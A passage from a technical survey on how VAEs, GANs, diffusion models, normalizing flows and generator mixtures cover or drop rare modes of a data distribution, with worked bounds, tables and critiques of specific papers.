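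The mismatch can also favor a rare class. If a rare image resembles a blend of two common ones, the VAE can give it a region between them, where the prior is dense. In one of Kalinin's calculations, a class with 3% of the data received 5.6% of the prior this way. In other settings, the rare image got no region of its own and only altered the blends the decoder already produced. Smoothing the images before comparing them changed the outcome in some cases.

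### The limit on smooth maps

People often sample from a VAE by taking the decoder's output f(z) without adding its noise. The generator is then a fixed map applied to Gaussian noise, as in a GAN. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how well any such map can fit a multimodal distribution. The limit depends on the map's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two latent codes.

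Take data made of two equally common Gaussians, each of width σ, with centers a distance D apart. A map that produces this distribution exactly needs

L ≥ σ · exp(D²/(8σ²))

In one dimension, the reason is that a map with slope f′(z) turns the density φ(z) of the Gaussian noise into φ(z)/f′(z). By symmetry, the code z = 0 goes to the midpoint between the modes. The noise density at z = 0 is 1/√(2π) and the data density at the midpoint is exp(−D²/(8σ²))/(σ√(2π)), so the slope there must be their ratio, σ exp(D²/(8σ²)). Salmona and colleagues extend the bound to any dimension with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which a half-space has the smallest boundary among all regions containing a given share of a Gaussian's probability.

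If one mode has weight λ, the bound is multiplied by exp(−t²/2), where t is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability λ. For λ = 1%, t is −2.33 and the factor is 0.067.

A map with a smaller L must miss the target by some total variation (TV). With Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t, the result for equal modes of width σ = 1 is

TV ≥ Φ(D/(4L)) − ½ − ½ · [Φ(3D/4) − Φ(D/4)]

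(The main text of the paper prints one integration limit wrongly; this follows the proof in its appendix.)

| D/σ | Smallest L, equal modes | Smallest L, one mode at 1% | TV at least, if L = 1 | TV at least, if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4σ | 0.5σ | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 90σ | 6σ | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 270,000σ | 18,000σ | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are for equal modes with σ = 1.

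When the modes are completely disconnected, Salmona and colleagues' lower bound on TV is positive for every finite L. The bound never exceeds the weight of the smaller mode, because a generator can always avoid the gap by dropping that mode.

A cap on L can also cut off the outer edge of a single mode. *Complexity Matters* (2023) gives an example in which the noise is uniform between 0 and 1. If the slope is at most 100, the generator's density is at least 1/100 wherever it is positive. When fitted to a standard normal distribution, the generator matches it out to about 2.7 standard deviations, spreads the remaining probability evenly out to about 3.05, and generates nothing beyond that. About 0.23% of the data lie outside this range, so ψ is 0.

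### What Salmona and colleagues observed

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 samples from two equal bell curves of width 1. The VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator had the same architecture. With the centers 20 apart, L would have to be at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, for an exact match.

The VAE produced both modes but also many samples between them. The GAN left the gap nearly empty but lost parts of the modes. The diffusion model avoided both problems. The GAN's generator had a much larger Lipschitz constant than the VAE's decoder, but both constants were far too small to fit the data once the modes were far apart. Both models put about as little probability in the gap as their constants allowed.

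They then applied spectral normalization to the GAN's generator, which limited L to about 1, and the GAN collapsed onto one mode. When they instead used a penalty to steer L toward 5, 15 or 25, the GAN began to produce both modes, but it became more prone to collapse as L rose. The VAE's L rose roughly in proportion to the number of decoder layers, but only slowly with longer training.

For their image experiment, Salmona and colleagues made 10,000 noisy copies of one picture of a 3 and 10,000 of one picture of a 7. Neither the VAE nor the GAN learned to generate the noisy images. The diffusion model separated the two digits but got their proportions wrong. All three did better on the real 3s and 7s of MNIST, though the VAE still produced images between the digits. Salmona and colleagues suggest that the real digits are less separated than the artificial modes.

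### If the VAE keeps its decoder noise

A VAE that adds its noise when sampling outputs f(z) + c·ε, where ε is a fresh Gaussian vector. This is also a smooth function of the longer Gaussian vector (z, ε), with a Lipschitz constant of at most √(L² + c²). For a fixed c, the theorem therefore still applies, with that constant in place of L.

Noise makes an exact match harder for the network. It supplies part of each mode's width, so f(z) must produce two narrower modes the same distance apart. With D = 6σ and c = σ/2, the required L rises from 90σ to about 350σ. Some decoders learn a noise level that changes with the code. The combined map may then have no finite Lipschitz constant, in which case the theorem does not rule out an exact match.

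The Lipschitz limit restricts how cleanly a generator can separate modes, so it mainly limits fidelity, which pointwise coverage does not measure. In the one-dimensional experiment, the VAE covered both modes with lower fidelity, while the GAN kept the gap between them clear but lost coverage.

### Newer designs

The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) describes blending of distinct subpopulations as the typical failure of a VAE with a single-peaked prior, and names mixture priors as a remedy. A mixture prior has several peaks, so the decoder can use a different peak for each mode instead of stretching one Gaussian across the gaps. If the mixture weights are adjustable, a rare mode can get a peak of the right size. As is familiar from fitting mixtures, though, a mode benefits only if training places a component on it.

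A more thorough change is to fit the prior after training the autoencoder. Dai and Wipf proposed training a second VAE on the codes of the first, while latent diffusion models train a diffusion model on the codes. Both replace the fixed prior in g(x) ≥ ψ·rec(x) with a learned one, so the share of each mode depends on how well the second model covers the codes. The autoencoder no longer has to make its codes fit a Gaussian, so practitioners can give the KL term very little weight. Data that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct is still lost, because no choice of codes can recover it.

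Hierarchical VAEs use several layers of codes and learn a prior for each layer that depends on the layers above. This allows more complicated posteriors and priors, which reduces both the encoder's error and the mismatch with the prior. It also relaxes the Lipschitz limit, because the stretching factors of successive stages multiply. Ten stages that each stretch by 3.5 can reach the factor of 270,000 needed for two modes of width 1 that are 10 apart. Hierarchical VAEs still train on an average ELBO, so a mode with weight w counts only in proportion to w.

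| Setting | What the VAE does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Common modes far apart, small decoder noise | Covers them, with some blends in between | Every example needs a reconstruction, but the encoder's Gaussians overlap |
| Modes less than about 2c√β apart | Blurs them into one | The code is worth less than it costs |
| 1% mode between about 4c and 10c away | Covers or drops it, depending on the start of training | The merged solution is a local minimum |
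| Rare mode much farther away | Produces it, but far too rarely | Its codes lie in the tail of the prior |
| Images on a thin surface, learned decoder noise | May reach every mode but in the wrong proportions | Shrinking the noise raises the likelihood more than correct weights do |
| Prior fitted to the codes afterwards | Covers about as well as the second model does | The learned prior sets the share of each mode |

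## Diffusion and flow models: how mode weights are learned, and how they shift

A diffusion model generates a sample in hundreds of small steps, while a hierarchical VAE uses a few. It therefore largely avoids the Lipschitz limit on single-pass generators, and Salmona and colleagues found that a diffusion model's network needed only a modest slope to separate modes. The encoder only adds noise and is not learned, so it cannot merge two modes by collapsing.

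### Noising, denoising and sampling

The noising process mixes a data point x₀ with a vector of Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The noise schedule sets how α_t falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1. If p_t is the distribution of x_t, then p₀ is the data distribution P, and p₁ is almost a standard Gaussian.

The score is the gradient of the log density, ∇log p_t(x). It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. A sampler that knows the score at every noise level can run the noising backward:

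1. Draw x from a standard Gaussian.
2. For each small time step dt from t = 1 down to t = 0, move x by (½β_t·x + β_t·∇log p_t(x))·dt and add Gaussian noise of variance β_t·dt. Here β_t is the rate at which −ln α_t grows.

The true score is unknown, so a network s(x, t) has to learn it. Each training step picks an example, adds noise to get x_t, and trains the network to predict −ε/√(1 − α_t), which is the score of x_t given that example. The average of this target over all the examples that could have produced x_t equals the true score. The training loss therefore differs from the error against the true score only by a term that does not depend on the network.

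### From score error to forward KL

Let e_t² be the average of ‖s(x, t) − ∇log p_t(x)‖² over x drawn from p_t. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage*, show that the forward KL between the true and learned backward processes is a weighted average of e_t², up to a constant. A sample is the end point of such a process, and discarding the rest of the path can't increase a KL divergence, so

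KL(P||G) ≤ KL(p₁||N(0, I)) + ½ ∫ β_t · e_t² dt

The first term is negligible under the usual schedules, and Pinsker's inequality turns the bound into one on total variation.

This is the guarantee that maximum likelihood gives, and it has the same weakness for rare modes, because each e_t² is an average over noised data and a 1% mode supplies 1% of the points. Wang and colleagues also note that practical implementations often drop the weight β_t/2, after which the loss is no longer the forward KL between the path distributions.

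### Why the score seems to hide the mode weights

Suppose data are split equally between two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centers 10 apart. Changing the split to 20 to 80 barely changes the score near either center, because the score is the gradient of the log density, and multiplying a density by a constant leaves that gradient the same. The score changes noticeably only within about half a unit of the midpoint, where about three data points in a million fall.

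A sampler that uses only the score of the clean data therefore has almost no information about the weights. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) compares a diffusion model with Langevin sampling, which follows the clean score and adds noise, on a widely separated Gaussian mixture. Only the diffusion model recovered the weights.

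This happens because noise makes the modes overlap. Noising brings their centers closer together but preserves their weights, so a 20/80 mixture becomes a 20/80 mixture of the two noised modes. The table gives the squared difference between the scores for a 50/50 and a 20/80 split, averaged over the 50/50 data.

| α_t | Distance between centers | Mean squared score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 10 | 0.000006 |
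| 0.25 | 5 | 0.033 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.145 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |

With too little noise the modes don't overlap, and with too much they become indistinguishable.

The total over all noise levels has a simple form. Apply the same noising to two data distributions P and Q. The KL between the two processes is KL(P||Q), because only their starting points differ. Computing the same quantity backward in time gives

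½ ∫ β_t · E‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖² dt = KL(P||Q) − KL(p₁||q₁)

When the modes are well separated but have the wrong weights, the right side is nearly the KL divergence between the two sets of weights. For 50/50 against 20/80, this is 0.22 nats, however far apart the modes are. The score depends on the weights, but the penalty for getting a rare mode's weight wrong is no larger than under maximum likelihood.

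### The sensitivity index

Dennehy and colleagues measure how strongly the loss reacts to a wrong weight. Let p^(γ) be a mixture in which one component has weight γ, and let γ* be the true weight. Their loss ℓ averages (1 − α_t) times the squared score difference over t. The diffusion score sensitivity index is

L(γ*) = min over γ of ℓ(p^(γ), p^(γ*)) / (γ − γ*)²

If the learned scores are those of some mixture in the family and the loss is at most δ, the weight error is at most √(δ/L).

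Dennehy and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, an estimator that sees the score only through added noise can recover γ better from an intermediate noise level than from the clean data. By the data processing inequality, noised samples can't carry more information about γ than clean ones, but they point out that the sampler works from learned scores, not from samples. The inequality doesn't rule out their result because no processing of the noisy clean-data score can reproduce the intermediate one.

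Their main theorem covers two Gaussians with identity covariance in any dimension, at distance D, under the linear schedule β_t = β₁·t. For weights γ between a and 1 − a,

L ≥ (1 − Φ(D·√α₁)) · (√(k² + 16) − k) · exp(−(k² + k)/4) / (7·β₁·γ*(1 − γ*))

where k = ln((1 − a)/a) + |ln((1 − γ*)/γ*)| and α₁ is the final value of α_t. The dimension does not appear, because the weights affect the score only along the line between the two centers.

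The theorem is much weaker for rare modes than for common ones. With β₁ = 20, D = 9, γ* = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the bound is about 0.006. With γ* = 0.01 and a = 0.001, it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which guarantees nothing in practice. The theorem also excludes generators that give the mode a share below a, so it does not cover complete mode dropping. The proof sets the loss weight to 1 instead of 1 − α_t; the weighted case is harder, according to the paper.

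The numerical results are better. At D = 9 the index stays above a floor for every γ*, given as 0.37 in the text and 0.27 in a figure caption. But the resulting guarantee still subtracts a fixed amount from the weight, as total variation does. With a floor of 0.27, the loss must be below about 0.00003 for the guarantee to rule out a missing 1% mode. The index is a minimum over all wrong weights, so it overstates how easily a rare mode can vanish.

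### Noise schedules that shift the weights

In the example with centers 10 apart, most of the information about the weights lies where α_t is between 0.01 and 0.25. A linear schedule with β₁ = 20 and 100 steps has about 31 steps in that range. A schedule that crosses the range ten times faster has about 3.

With exact scores and infinitely small steps, the sampler would reproduce P under any schedule, but with coarse steps the schedule matters. Dennehy and colleagues gave the sampler the exact score of a Gaussian mixture with γ* = 0.6 and cut the steps to 100. As they lowered the index by changing the schedule, the generated weight became more biased and more variable, while the means and covariances of the modes stayed accurate.

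They repeated the test on handwritten 1s and 8s, compressed to 12 dimensions by an autoencoder, with 1s making up 40% of the data. The standard linear schedule reproduced the share of 1s with a relative error of 1%. Applying a modified schedule that reduced the index tenfold to the trained model gave a relative error of 31%, or about 12 percentage points, though the images looked about as good as before.

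Fast samplers often use schedules that need few steps, so they are the most prone to this error. The tests used only two modes and moderate weights. The index is also hard to use to check a real model, because computing it requires the true weight and the true score. For the digits, Dennehy and colleagues had to train substitute models at a series of known weights.

### Guidance

Text-to-image models usually sample with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt c. With guidance strength η, the sampler replaces the score by

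(1 + η)·∇log p_t(x|c) − η·∇log p_t(x)

On clean data this is the score of a sharpened distribution proportional to p(x|c)·p(c|x)^η. At higher noise levels the match is only approximate. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) concludes that guidance systematically suppresses low-density modes. (The paper prints an exponent one lower, which does not fit its own guidance formula.)

Suppose an ordinary photograph of a dog fits the prompt "dog" with probability 0.99 and an ambiguous drawing of a dog fits with probability 0.5. At η = 6.5, the ratio of drawings to photographs falls to (0.5/0.99)^6.5 ≈ 0.012 times its original value. The sampler then almost never produces the drawings, even though the model has learned them.

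Several recent measurements agree with this:

- *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the guidance weight of Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5. Recall fell, and so did the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set of samples contains.
- *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) expresses the coverage that guidance removes in nats, so that a loss of 1 nat leaves 37% of the original. Across 100 ImageNet classes, the classes that lost more coverage also lost more diversity on the Vendi score. The relationship was strong for the sharpened distribution and moderate for the actual sampler.
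- *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) steered models toward bird species at various strengths. The recall of DiT, which predicts the noise, never exceeded about 0.49, while JiT-H reached 0.59. Under stronger guidance DiT's precision fell from 0.24 to 0.19, while its recall stayed low, at about 0.45.

The effect of guidance also depends on its timing. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that strong guidance early in sampling reduces global diversity, while strong guidance late makes samples more alike in their fine details. For a prompt about a futuristic city, strong late guidance produced nearly identical flying cars across samples. The early effect fits the account of the weights above, since a sample commits to a mode while the noise is still high. The paper recommends weak guidance at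 the start and end of sampling and strong guidance in the middle.

A generator can also shift class proportions without losing any class. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025), a method that chooses which class to steer toward during sampling produced ImageNet classes unevenly at a guidance scale of 10. Classes that suited a wider range of starting noise appeared more often. To compare the method fairly with ordinary guidance, the researchers drew extra samples and rebalanced the classes, which removed this shift from the comparison.

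### Distillation and rewards

Distillation trains a fast generator, often with a single step, to imitate a slow diffusion model. One family of methods adds noise to the fast generator's samples and minimizes the reverse KL to the teacher's noised distribution. The gradient depends on the difference between the two distributions' scores at the generator's noised samples. Noise makes those samples overlap with a missing mode, which leaves a weak pull toward it. Dropping a rare mode adds little to the reverse KL even without noise, and adds less as the noise level rises.

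Published recall scores do not isolate this effect. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that distilled models generally fall short of the best combinations of fidelity and recall. The two examples it gives, progressive distillation and consistency distillation, had moderate recall and clearly worse FID than ADM, a standard diffusion model. But both methods learn by matching a teacher's outputs along its sampling path, not by minimizing reverse KL. The paper's own sampler steers samples toward low-density regions, which raises recall but worsens FID.

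Fine-tuning on a reward r(x), such as a score for how much people like an image, shifts the weights in a way we can calculate. A common objective starts from a trained generator G₀ and maximizes

E_G[r(x)] − κ·KL(G||G₀)

When a generator is trained to maximize a reward r(x), with a KL penalty of weight κ for departing from the original model g₀, the best generator has density g(x) = g₀(x)·e^(r(x)/κ)/Z, where Z makes the total 1. Guidance has the same form, with log p(c|x) as the reward and κ = 1/η. If a 1% mode scores one point lower than the rest and κ = 0.2, its share falls from 1% to about 0.007%. Without the KL penalty, the best generator would produce only the highest-scoring items.

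The new generator's coverage constant ψ relative to G₀ is the smallest value of e^(r(x)/κ)/Z. These constants multiply across stages, so if G₀ covers the data with constant ψ₁ and fine-tuning keeps at least a fraction ψ₂ of g₀ at every point, then g(x) ≥ ψ₁·ψ₂·p(x). One later stage with a very small ψ₂ can therefore undo good coverage from pretraining.

### Flows for a known density

In physics and chemistry the target is often known up to a constant, as p(x) ∝ e^(−U(x)) with a computable energy U, but there are no samples to learn from. A normalizing flow can compute its own density g(x), so the log-ratio

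z(x) = log (p(x)/g(x))

is available exactly at any point, apart from one unknown constant. Since ψ is e^(−max z), this setting comes closer than any other so far to measuring pointwise coverage directly. For diffusion samplers trained on such targets, Wang and colleagues have to estimate both the score and the density ratios from random draws.

Even with the formula, we still have to choose where to evaluate it. Reverse KL uses only the flow's own samples. Forward KL needs samples from P, and a common substitute is to reweight the flow's samples by p/g. With reverse KL or this substitute, training never evaluates z in a mode that the flow's samples don't reach.

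The usual quality check has the same blind spot. The effective sample size (ESS) of N samples with weights wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ) is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / (N · Σ wᵢ²)

and it equals 1 when all the weights are equal. With unlimited samples it would be e^(−D₂(P||G)), where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, and a missing mode would push it toward 0. But a flow that reproduces one of two equal modes perfectly and almost never visits the other gets equal weights on every sample it draws, and an ESS of 1. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, call this a fake ESS.

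Their remedy is to compare z at pairs of points:

X_ω = average of |z(y) − z(y′)|, with y and y′ drawn independently from ω

The unknown constant cancels, and X_ω is zero exactly when z is constant wherever ω has probability. The value of z is very high at points in a missing mode and very low at points the flow places between modes. Making z equal across these points pushes the flow into the modes and out of the gaps.

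The weighting distribution ω determines how much each mode counts. Suppose a flow gives a mode with 1% of the probability only a thousandth of its correct share. With ω = P, X_ω is about 0.14. If ω puts a quarter of its points in that mode, X_ω is about 2.6. Feng and colleagues build such an ω by scattering starting points with noise, moving each one downhill in energy to the nearest minimum, and spreading the points out with a short random walk. This finds modes in the wrong proportions, which is harmless because the loss only requires z to be equal at those points.

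The KLXX loss adds two variations to forward KL. One uses the approximate target samples, and the other uses an equal mixture of search points and flow samples. The table shows ESS on three two-dimensional targets, with coverage in parentheses. Coverage here is the share of reference points with a generated sample closer than their fifth-nearest reference neighbor.

| Target | Forward KL | Forward KL + X on target samples | FAB | KLXX |
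|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Well | 0.977 (0.760) | 0.991 (0.760) | 0.988 (0.962) | 0.989 (0.977) |
| Himmelblau, four wells | 0.978 (0.516) | 0.978 (0.516) | 0.984 (0.516) | 0.979 (1.000) |
| Sparse, four narrow modes | 0.914 (0.534) | 0.896 (0.233) | 0.982 (0.534) | 0.916 (1.000) |

On Himmelblau, forward KL found two of the four wells with an ESS of 0.978. FAB minimizes the order-2 divergence, which is stricter than forward KL, but it missed the same wells because its estimate also starts from the flow's samples. Feng and colleagues ran FAB without its replay buffer, so the original may do better. The improvement came from the search points, since adding the variation on target samples alone did not help, and on Sparse it left the flow on a single mode.

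Each entry comes from one training run. The reference points also come from the search procedure, so the coverage score leaves out any mode that the search misses. Feng and colleagues prove that the two variations tighten their bound on forward KL when the target samples are biased, but by at most 1 nat.

### A mode-coverage theorem for flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity at each point and time. To generate a sample, the model moves a noise point along these velocities to the data, usually without adding noise on the way. *Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* (2026) adds a constraint and derives a theorem about mode coverage from it.

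Let μ_t be the distribution of the moving points at time t, from noise at t = 0 to data at t = T, and let H(μ_t) be its entropy, the average of −log density. The constraint limits how fast the distribution may concentrate:

dH(μ_t)/dt ≥ −λ

The theorem concerns chosen mode regions A₁, …, A_K. It assumes that both the noise and the final distribution give each A_k at least some probability a_k > 0, that both have finite entropy, and that some path between them satisfies the constraint. The appendix adds that the density is positive almost everywhere at all times. The conclusion is that there are constants b_k > 0 with

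μ_t(A_k) ≥ b_k at every time t

The theorem assumes that the final distribution is the data distribution, so it also assumes coverage at the end. It proves that no mode loses all its probability mass along the way. Its finite-entropy condition also excludes data that lie on a low-dimensional surface, as images may.

Even the intermediate result barely depends on the constraint. If the density is always positive and the probability of A_k changes continuously, that probability has a positive minimum over the closed interval from 0 to T. Entropy control is needed only for a lower bound that depends solely on λ and the two end distributions, and the proof of that bound has a gap. One lemma claims that entropy must be falling whenever a mode has little probability, but a path can stay for a while at one distribution where a mode has little probability, and its entropy is constant during that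 time.

The paper also constructs nearly optimal unconstrained paths that leave a mode almost empty midway. Those paths still end at the data distribution, so the final samples lose nothing. In a toy test with eight Gaussian clusters, the constrained method kept all eight.

A trained network only approximates the ideal velocities, so its samples do not follow the data distribution exactly. The paper's separate stability theorem limits the resulting change in a region's probability to a constant times the size of the errors. A mode whose share is smaller than that limit can still disappear.

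## Building a mixture of generators that covers every training point

Zhong and colleagues directly target the coverage constant ψ. They train many ordinary generators in sequence, each on data reweighted toward the points that previous generators missed, and combine them into a mixture. They prove that if every generator comes reasonably close to its own training distribution, the mixture gives every training point at least a fixed fraction of its true probability.

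### A game between generators and data points

The argument starts from a two-player game in which Alice chooses a generator from some family, such as all GANs with a given architecture, and Bob chooses a data point x. Alice scores 1 if her generator covers x, meaning that g(x) ≥ δ·p(x) for a fixed threshold δ, and 0 otherwise. Both players may randomize, so Alice can choose a mixture of generators and Bob can choose a distribution Q over data points.

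By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it does not matter who commits first. Suppose Bob has to reveal Q, and Alice then trains a generator on it. If she can always get within total variation γ of Q, the points she leaves uncovered have a probability under Q of at most 2δ + γ:

- Points where q(x) is below δ·p(x) hold at most δ of Q.
- At the other uncovered points, q(x) is above g(x). The excess adds up to at most γ, and g itself adds up to at most δ because it is below δ·p(x) there.

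With δ = ¼ and γ = 0.1, Alice's expected score is at least 0.4 against every Q. By the theorem, she can do equally well even if Bob sees her mixture before picking the worst point for her. So at every x, generators that make up at least 40% of the mixture have g(x) ≥ ¼·p(x). The mixture's probability at x is then at least 0.4 × ¼ = 0.1 times p(x), so the mixture has ψ ≥ 0.1.

A finer scoring rule gives a much better constant. Let Alice score the ratio g(x)/p(x) itself, and write m(x) for the smaller of q(x) and g(x). Against any Q her expected score is

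Σ q(x)·g(x)/p(x) ≥ Σ m(x)²/p(x) ≥ (Σ m(x))² ≥ (1 − γ)²

where the middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the last holds because Σ m(x) equals 1 minus the total variation between Q and G. For a finite set of points, some mixture therefore has ψ ≥ (1 − γ)², or 0.81 when γ = 0.1. Both arguments prove only that a good mixture exists.

### Doubling the weights of uncovered points

Zhong and colleagues construct a mixture using multiplicative weights, a standard way to find good strategies for a game by playing it repeatedly. For n training examples, the algorithm runs as follows.

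1. Give every example the weight 1/n.
2. Train a generator G_t on examples drawn in proportion to their weights.
3. Train a discriminator to tell G_t's samples from the reweighted examples, and use its scores to estimate g_t(x) at every example. If G_t is a GAN, its own discriminator will do.
4. Double the weight of every example where the estimate is below δ/n. Leave the other weights alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are T generators. To produce a sample, pick one of the T at random, with equal chances, and sample from it.

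Their worked example has seven training examples, five copies of A and two of B, and uses δ = ¼. Suppose the first generator collapses and produces only A. The ideal discriminator then gives A a score of 5/12 and B a score of 1, so the algorithm classifies A as covered and B as not covered. It doubles the weight of B from 2/7 to 4/7 and leaves A at 5/7. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the second generator trains on 5/9 A and 4/9 B.

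If the second generator fits that target exactly, the mixture produces A with probability 7/9 and B with probability 2/9. The true probabilities are 5/7 and 2/7, so ψ is 7/9, or 0.78. If the second generator also collapses onto A, B's weight doubles again and B makes up 8/13 of the third target, so a third generator that collapses onto the most common item produces only B. The mixture of three produces A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and ψ is 0.93, although every generator collapsed.

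### Why every point ends up covered

The proof tracks the total weight. Let ε = 2δ + γ, the bound from the game when the t-th training distribution replaces Bob's Q.

1. The weights add up to 1 at the start. In each round the uncovered points hold at most a share ε of the total, so doubling them multiplies the total by at most 1 + ε. After T rounds the total is at most (1 + ε)^T, which is at most e^(εT).
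2. A point left uncovered in k of the rounds has weight p(x)·2^k. No point can weigh more than the total, so k is at most log₂(1/p(x)) + εT/ln 2.
3. In each of the other T − k rounds, g_t(x) ≥ δ·p(x). The mixture averages the T generators, so its probability at x is at least δ·(1 − k/T)·p(x).

If p(x) is at least 2^(−ηT) for some η between 0 and 1, the first term in step 2 is at most ηT, and the coverage constant is at least

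ψ = (1 − (γ + 2δ)/ln 2 − η)·δ

The same bound holds for any set S with P(S) ≥ 2^(−ηT), with the average of k over S in place of k.

### What the constants come to

For γ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, Zhong and colleagues recommend a threshold δ of about ¼ and state that ψ is then at least 1/30, but their formula gives 1/32. Their appendix derives the best threshold, ((1 − η)·ln 2 − γ)/4, which is about 0.15 here and raises ψ to about 1/16. When γ = 0, ¼ is the best threshold for the bound from the game.

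An η of 0.01 also requires many generators. One image among 60,000 has a probability of about 2^(−15.9), so T has to be about 1,600. Zhong and colleagues correctly argue that a number of generators proportional to log n is enough, but the constant of proportionality is 1/η. They used 30 generators for the clothing mixture. With δ = ¼ and T = 30, the formula gives a negative value both for a single image and for the 100 "1"s taken together, so it guarantees nothing. The table therefore uses the best δ for each case, with γ = 0.1.

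| Guaranteed ψ | One image, T = 30 | The 100 "1"s together, T = 30 | One image, T = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.062 |
| Same proof with two steps tightened | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.16 |

The second row removes unnecessary slack from the proof. The generator gives its uncovered points a total probability of at most δ, so the training distribution gives them at most δ + γ, and ε can drop from 2δ + γ to δ + γ. The growth of the total weight also enters the formula only as log₂(1 + ε), which is less than ε/ln 2.

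### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem requires every generator to come within γ of its own reweighted target. Zhong and colleagues call this weaker than the usual goal of matching the data as closely as possible, and they argue that distributions over natural images are restricted enough for GANs to meet it. But later targets concentrate on the data that earlier generators covered poorly, so they may be harder to learn than the original data. A limited discriminator also cannot confirm that a generator is within γ of its target.

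The guarantee requires γ to be below ln 2, about 0.69, but the algorithm can still work when it isn't. For example, if the data have four equally common modes and each generator can produce only one of them, γ is 0.75. The three modes that the first generator misses double in weight, the next generator produces one of them, and after four rounds the mixture matches the data.

A GAN with continuous output gives any single image a probability of zero, so its total variation distance from a finite training set is 1, however good the GAN is. The theorem still holds for a continuous P, but running the algorithm on P requires a weight at every point of the space, and in practice only the training examples have one. A perfect discriminator would give every training image a score of 1, and the algorithm would double all the weights in every round. The proportions would not change, so the result would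 be T generators trained on the same data. The method therefore depends on a discriminator that scores similar images alike, so that its estimate at one image reflects the images around it.

Zhong and colleagues extend the theorem to imperfect discriminators under two conditions, which they describe as mild. In each round, covered points whose weights double by mistake may hold at most a share ε′ of the training distribution. And at every point x, among the rounds in which the discriminator judges x covered, the generator must really reach δ′·p(x) in at least a fraction λ. The constant becomes

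ψ = (1 − (γ + 2δ + ε′)/ln 2 − η)·δ′·λ

With ε′ = 0.05, δ′ = δ/2 and λ = 0.8, the best ψ at η = 0.01 falls from 0.062 to about 0.021. The condition on λ is harder to meet because it applies at every point separately. If the discriminator never detects that a rare mode is missing, λ is 0 there, which makes ψ 0 too.

Finally, Zhong and colleagues claim that if the mixture covers all n examples with constant ψ, then with high probability it covers all but a fraction ε of P, provided that n is at least of order

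T·log|𝒢| / ε

where |𝒢| is the number of essentially different generators in the family. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the proof above.) A mixture that fails on more than a share ε of P passes the test at n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, and there are at most |𝒢|^T mixtures to rule out.

The mixture can still miss a rare mode that falls within the excluded fraction ε, or any mode absent from the sample. To prevent all the "1"s from being excluded, ε must be below 0.0017. The generators for the clothing images have about 3.4 million weights each, and log|𝒢| is roughly proportional to that number. At one nat per weight, the condition requires about 60 billion images, whereas Zhong and colleagues had 60,100.

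### AdaGAN and the dispute about it

Zhong and colleagues were not the first to train generators in sequence. Tolstikhin, Gelly and colleagues (2017), in *AdaGAN*, adapted boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by reweighting the examples they get wrong. Their algorithm adds one generator at a time, with mixture weight β, to a mixture whose current density is g. The best target for the new generator is

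q(x) = max(λ·p(x) − (1 − β)·g(x), 0) / β

where λ, which is at most 1, makes the total equal 1. They prove that this target is the best one for every f-divergence. In effect, it is the part of the data distribution that the mixture still lacks.

If every new generator matches its target exactly, each step multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − β. The divergence reaches zero after finitely many steps if the first generator's density is never more than a fixed multiple of the data density. The mixture then equals P and ψ is 1, a better final result than Zhong and colleagues guarantee.

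The results for imperfect generators are weaker. For divergences such as JS, the new generator's divergence from its target must be less than β/4 times the mixture's current divergence from the data. This requirement gets stricter as the mixture grows, because β normally shrinks, and Tolstikhin and colleagues concede that it may be too strong to call weak learnability. A variant with a slightly different target requires only that the new generator be closer to its target than the mixture is to the data, but β must then exceed the share of the data that the mixture misses completely. Both proofs bound only an f-divergence. The result from Zhong and colleagues requires the same γ in every round.

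The reviews of Zhong and colleagues' paper that NeurIPS (2019) published include a disagreement about whether AdaGAN fails on rare modes. Zhong and colleagues told a reviewer that when one generator covers a major mode imperfectly, AdaGAN's next target may still give that mode most of its weight and prevent the new generator from learning the minor one. The reviewer was not fully convinced, arguing that AdaGAN also reduces the weight of well-fitted data exponentially.

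The formula for the target supports this claim. Because λ is at most 1, the target never gives a point more than 1/β times its data probability. Suppose a mixture fits the major mode perfectly and lacks a minor mode with 1/400 of the data. With β = ½, the next target is 0.5% minor mode and 99.5% major mode. If the generators have equal weights and keep missing the minor mode, its share of the target grows only in proportion to the number of rounds and reaches one half at round 200. Doubling the mode's weight each round gets it there in nine. The difference matters for a GAN that generates a mode only once the mode is common enough in its target. A generator that could exactly fit the target, with its 0.5% minor mode, would complete the mixture in one step.

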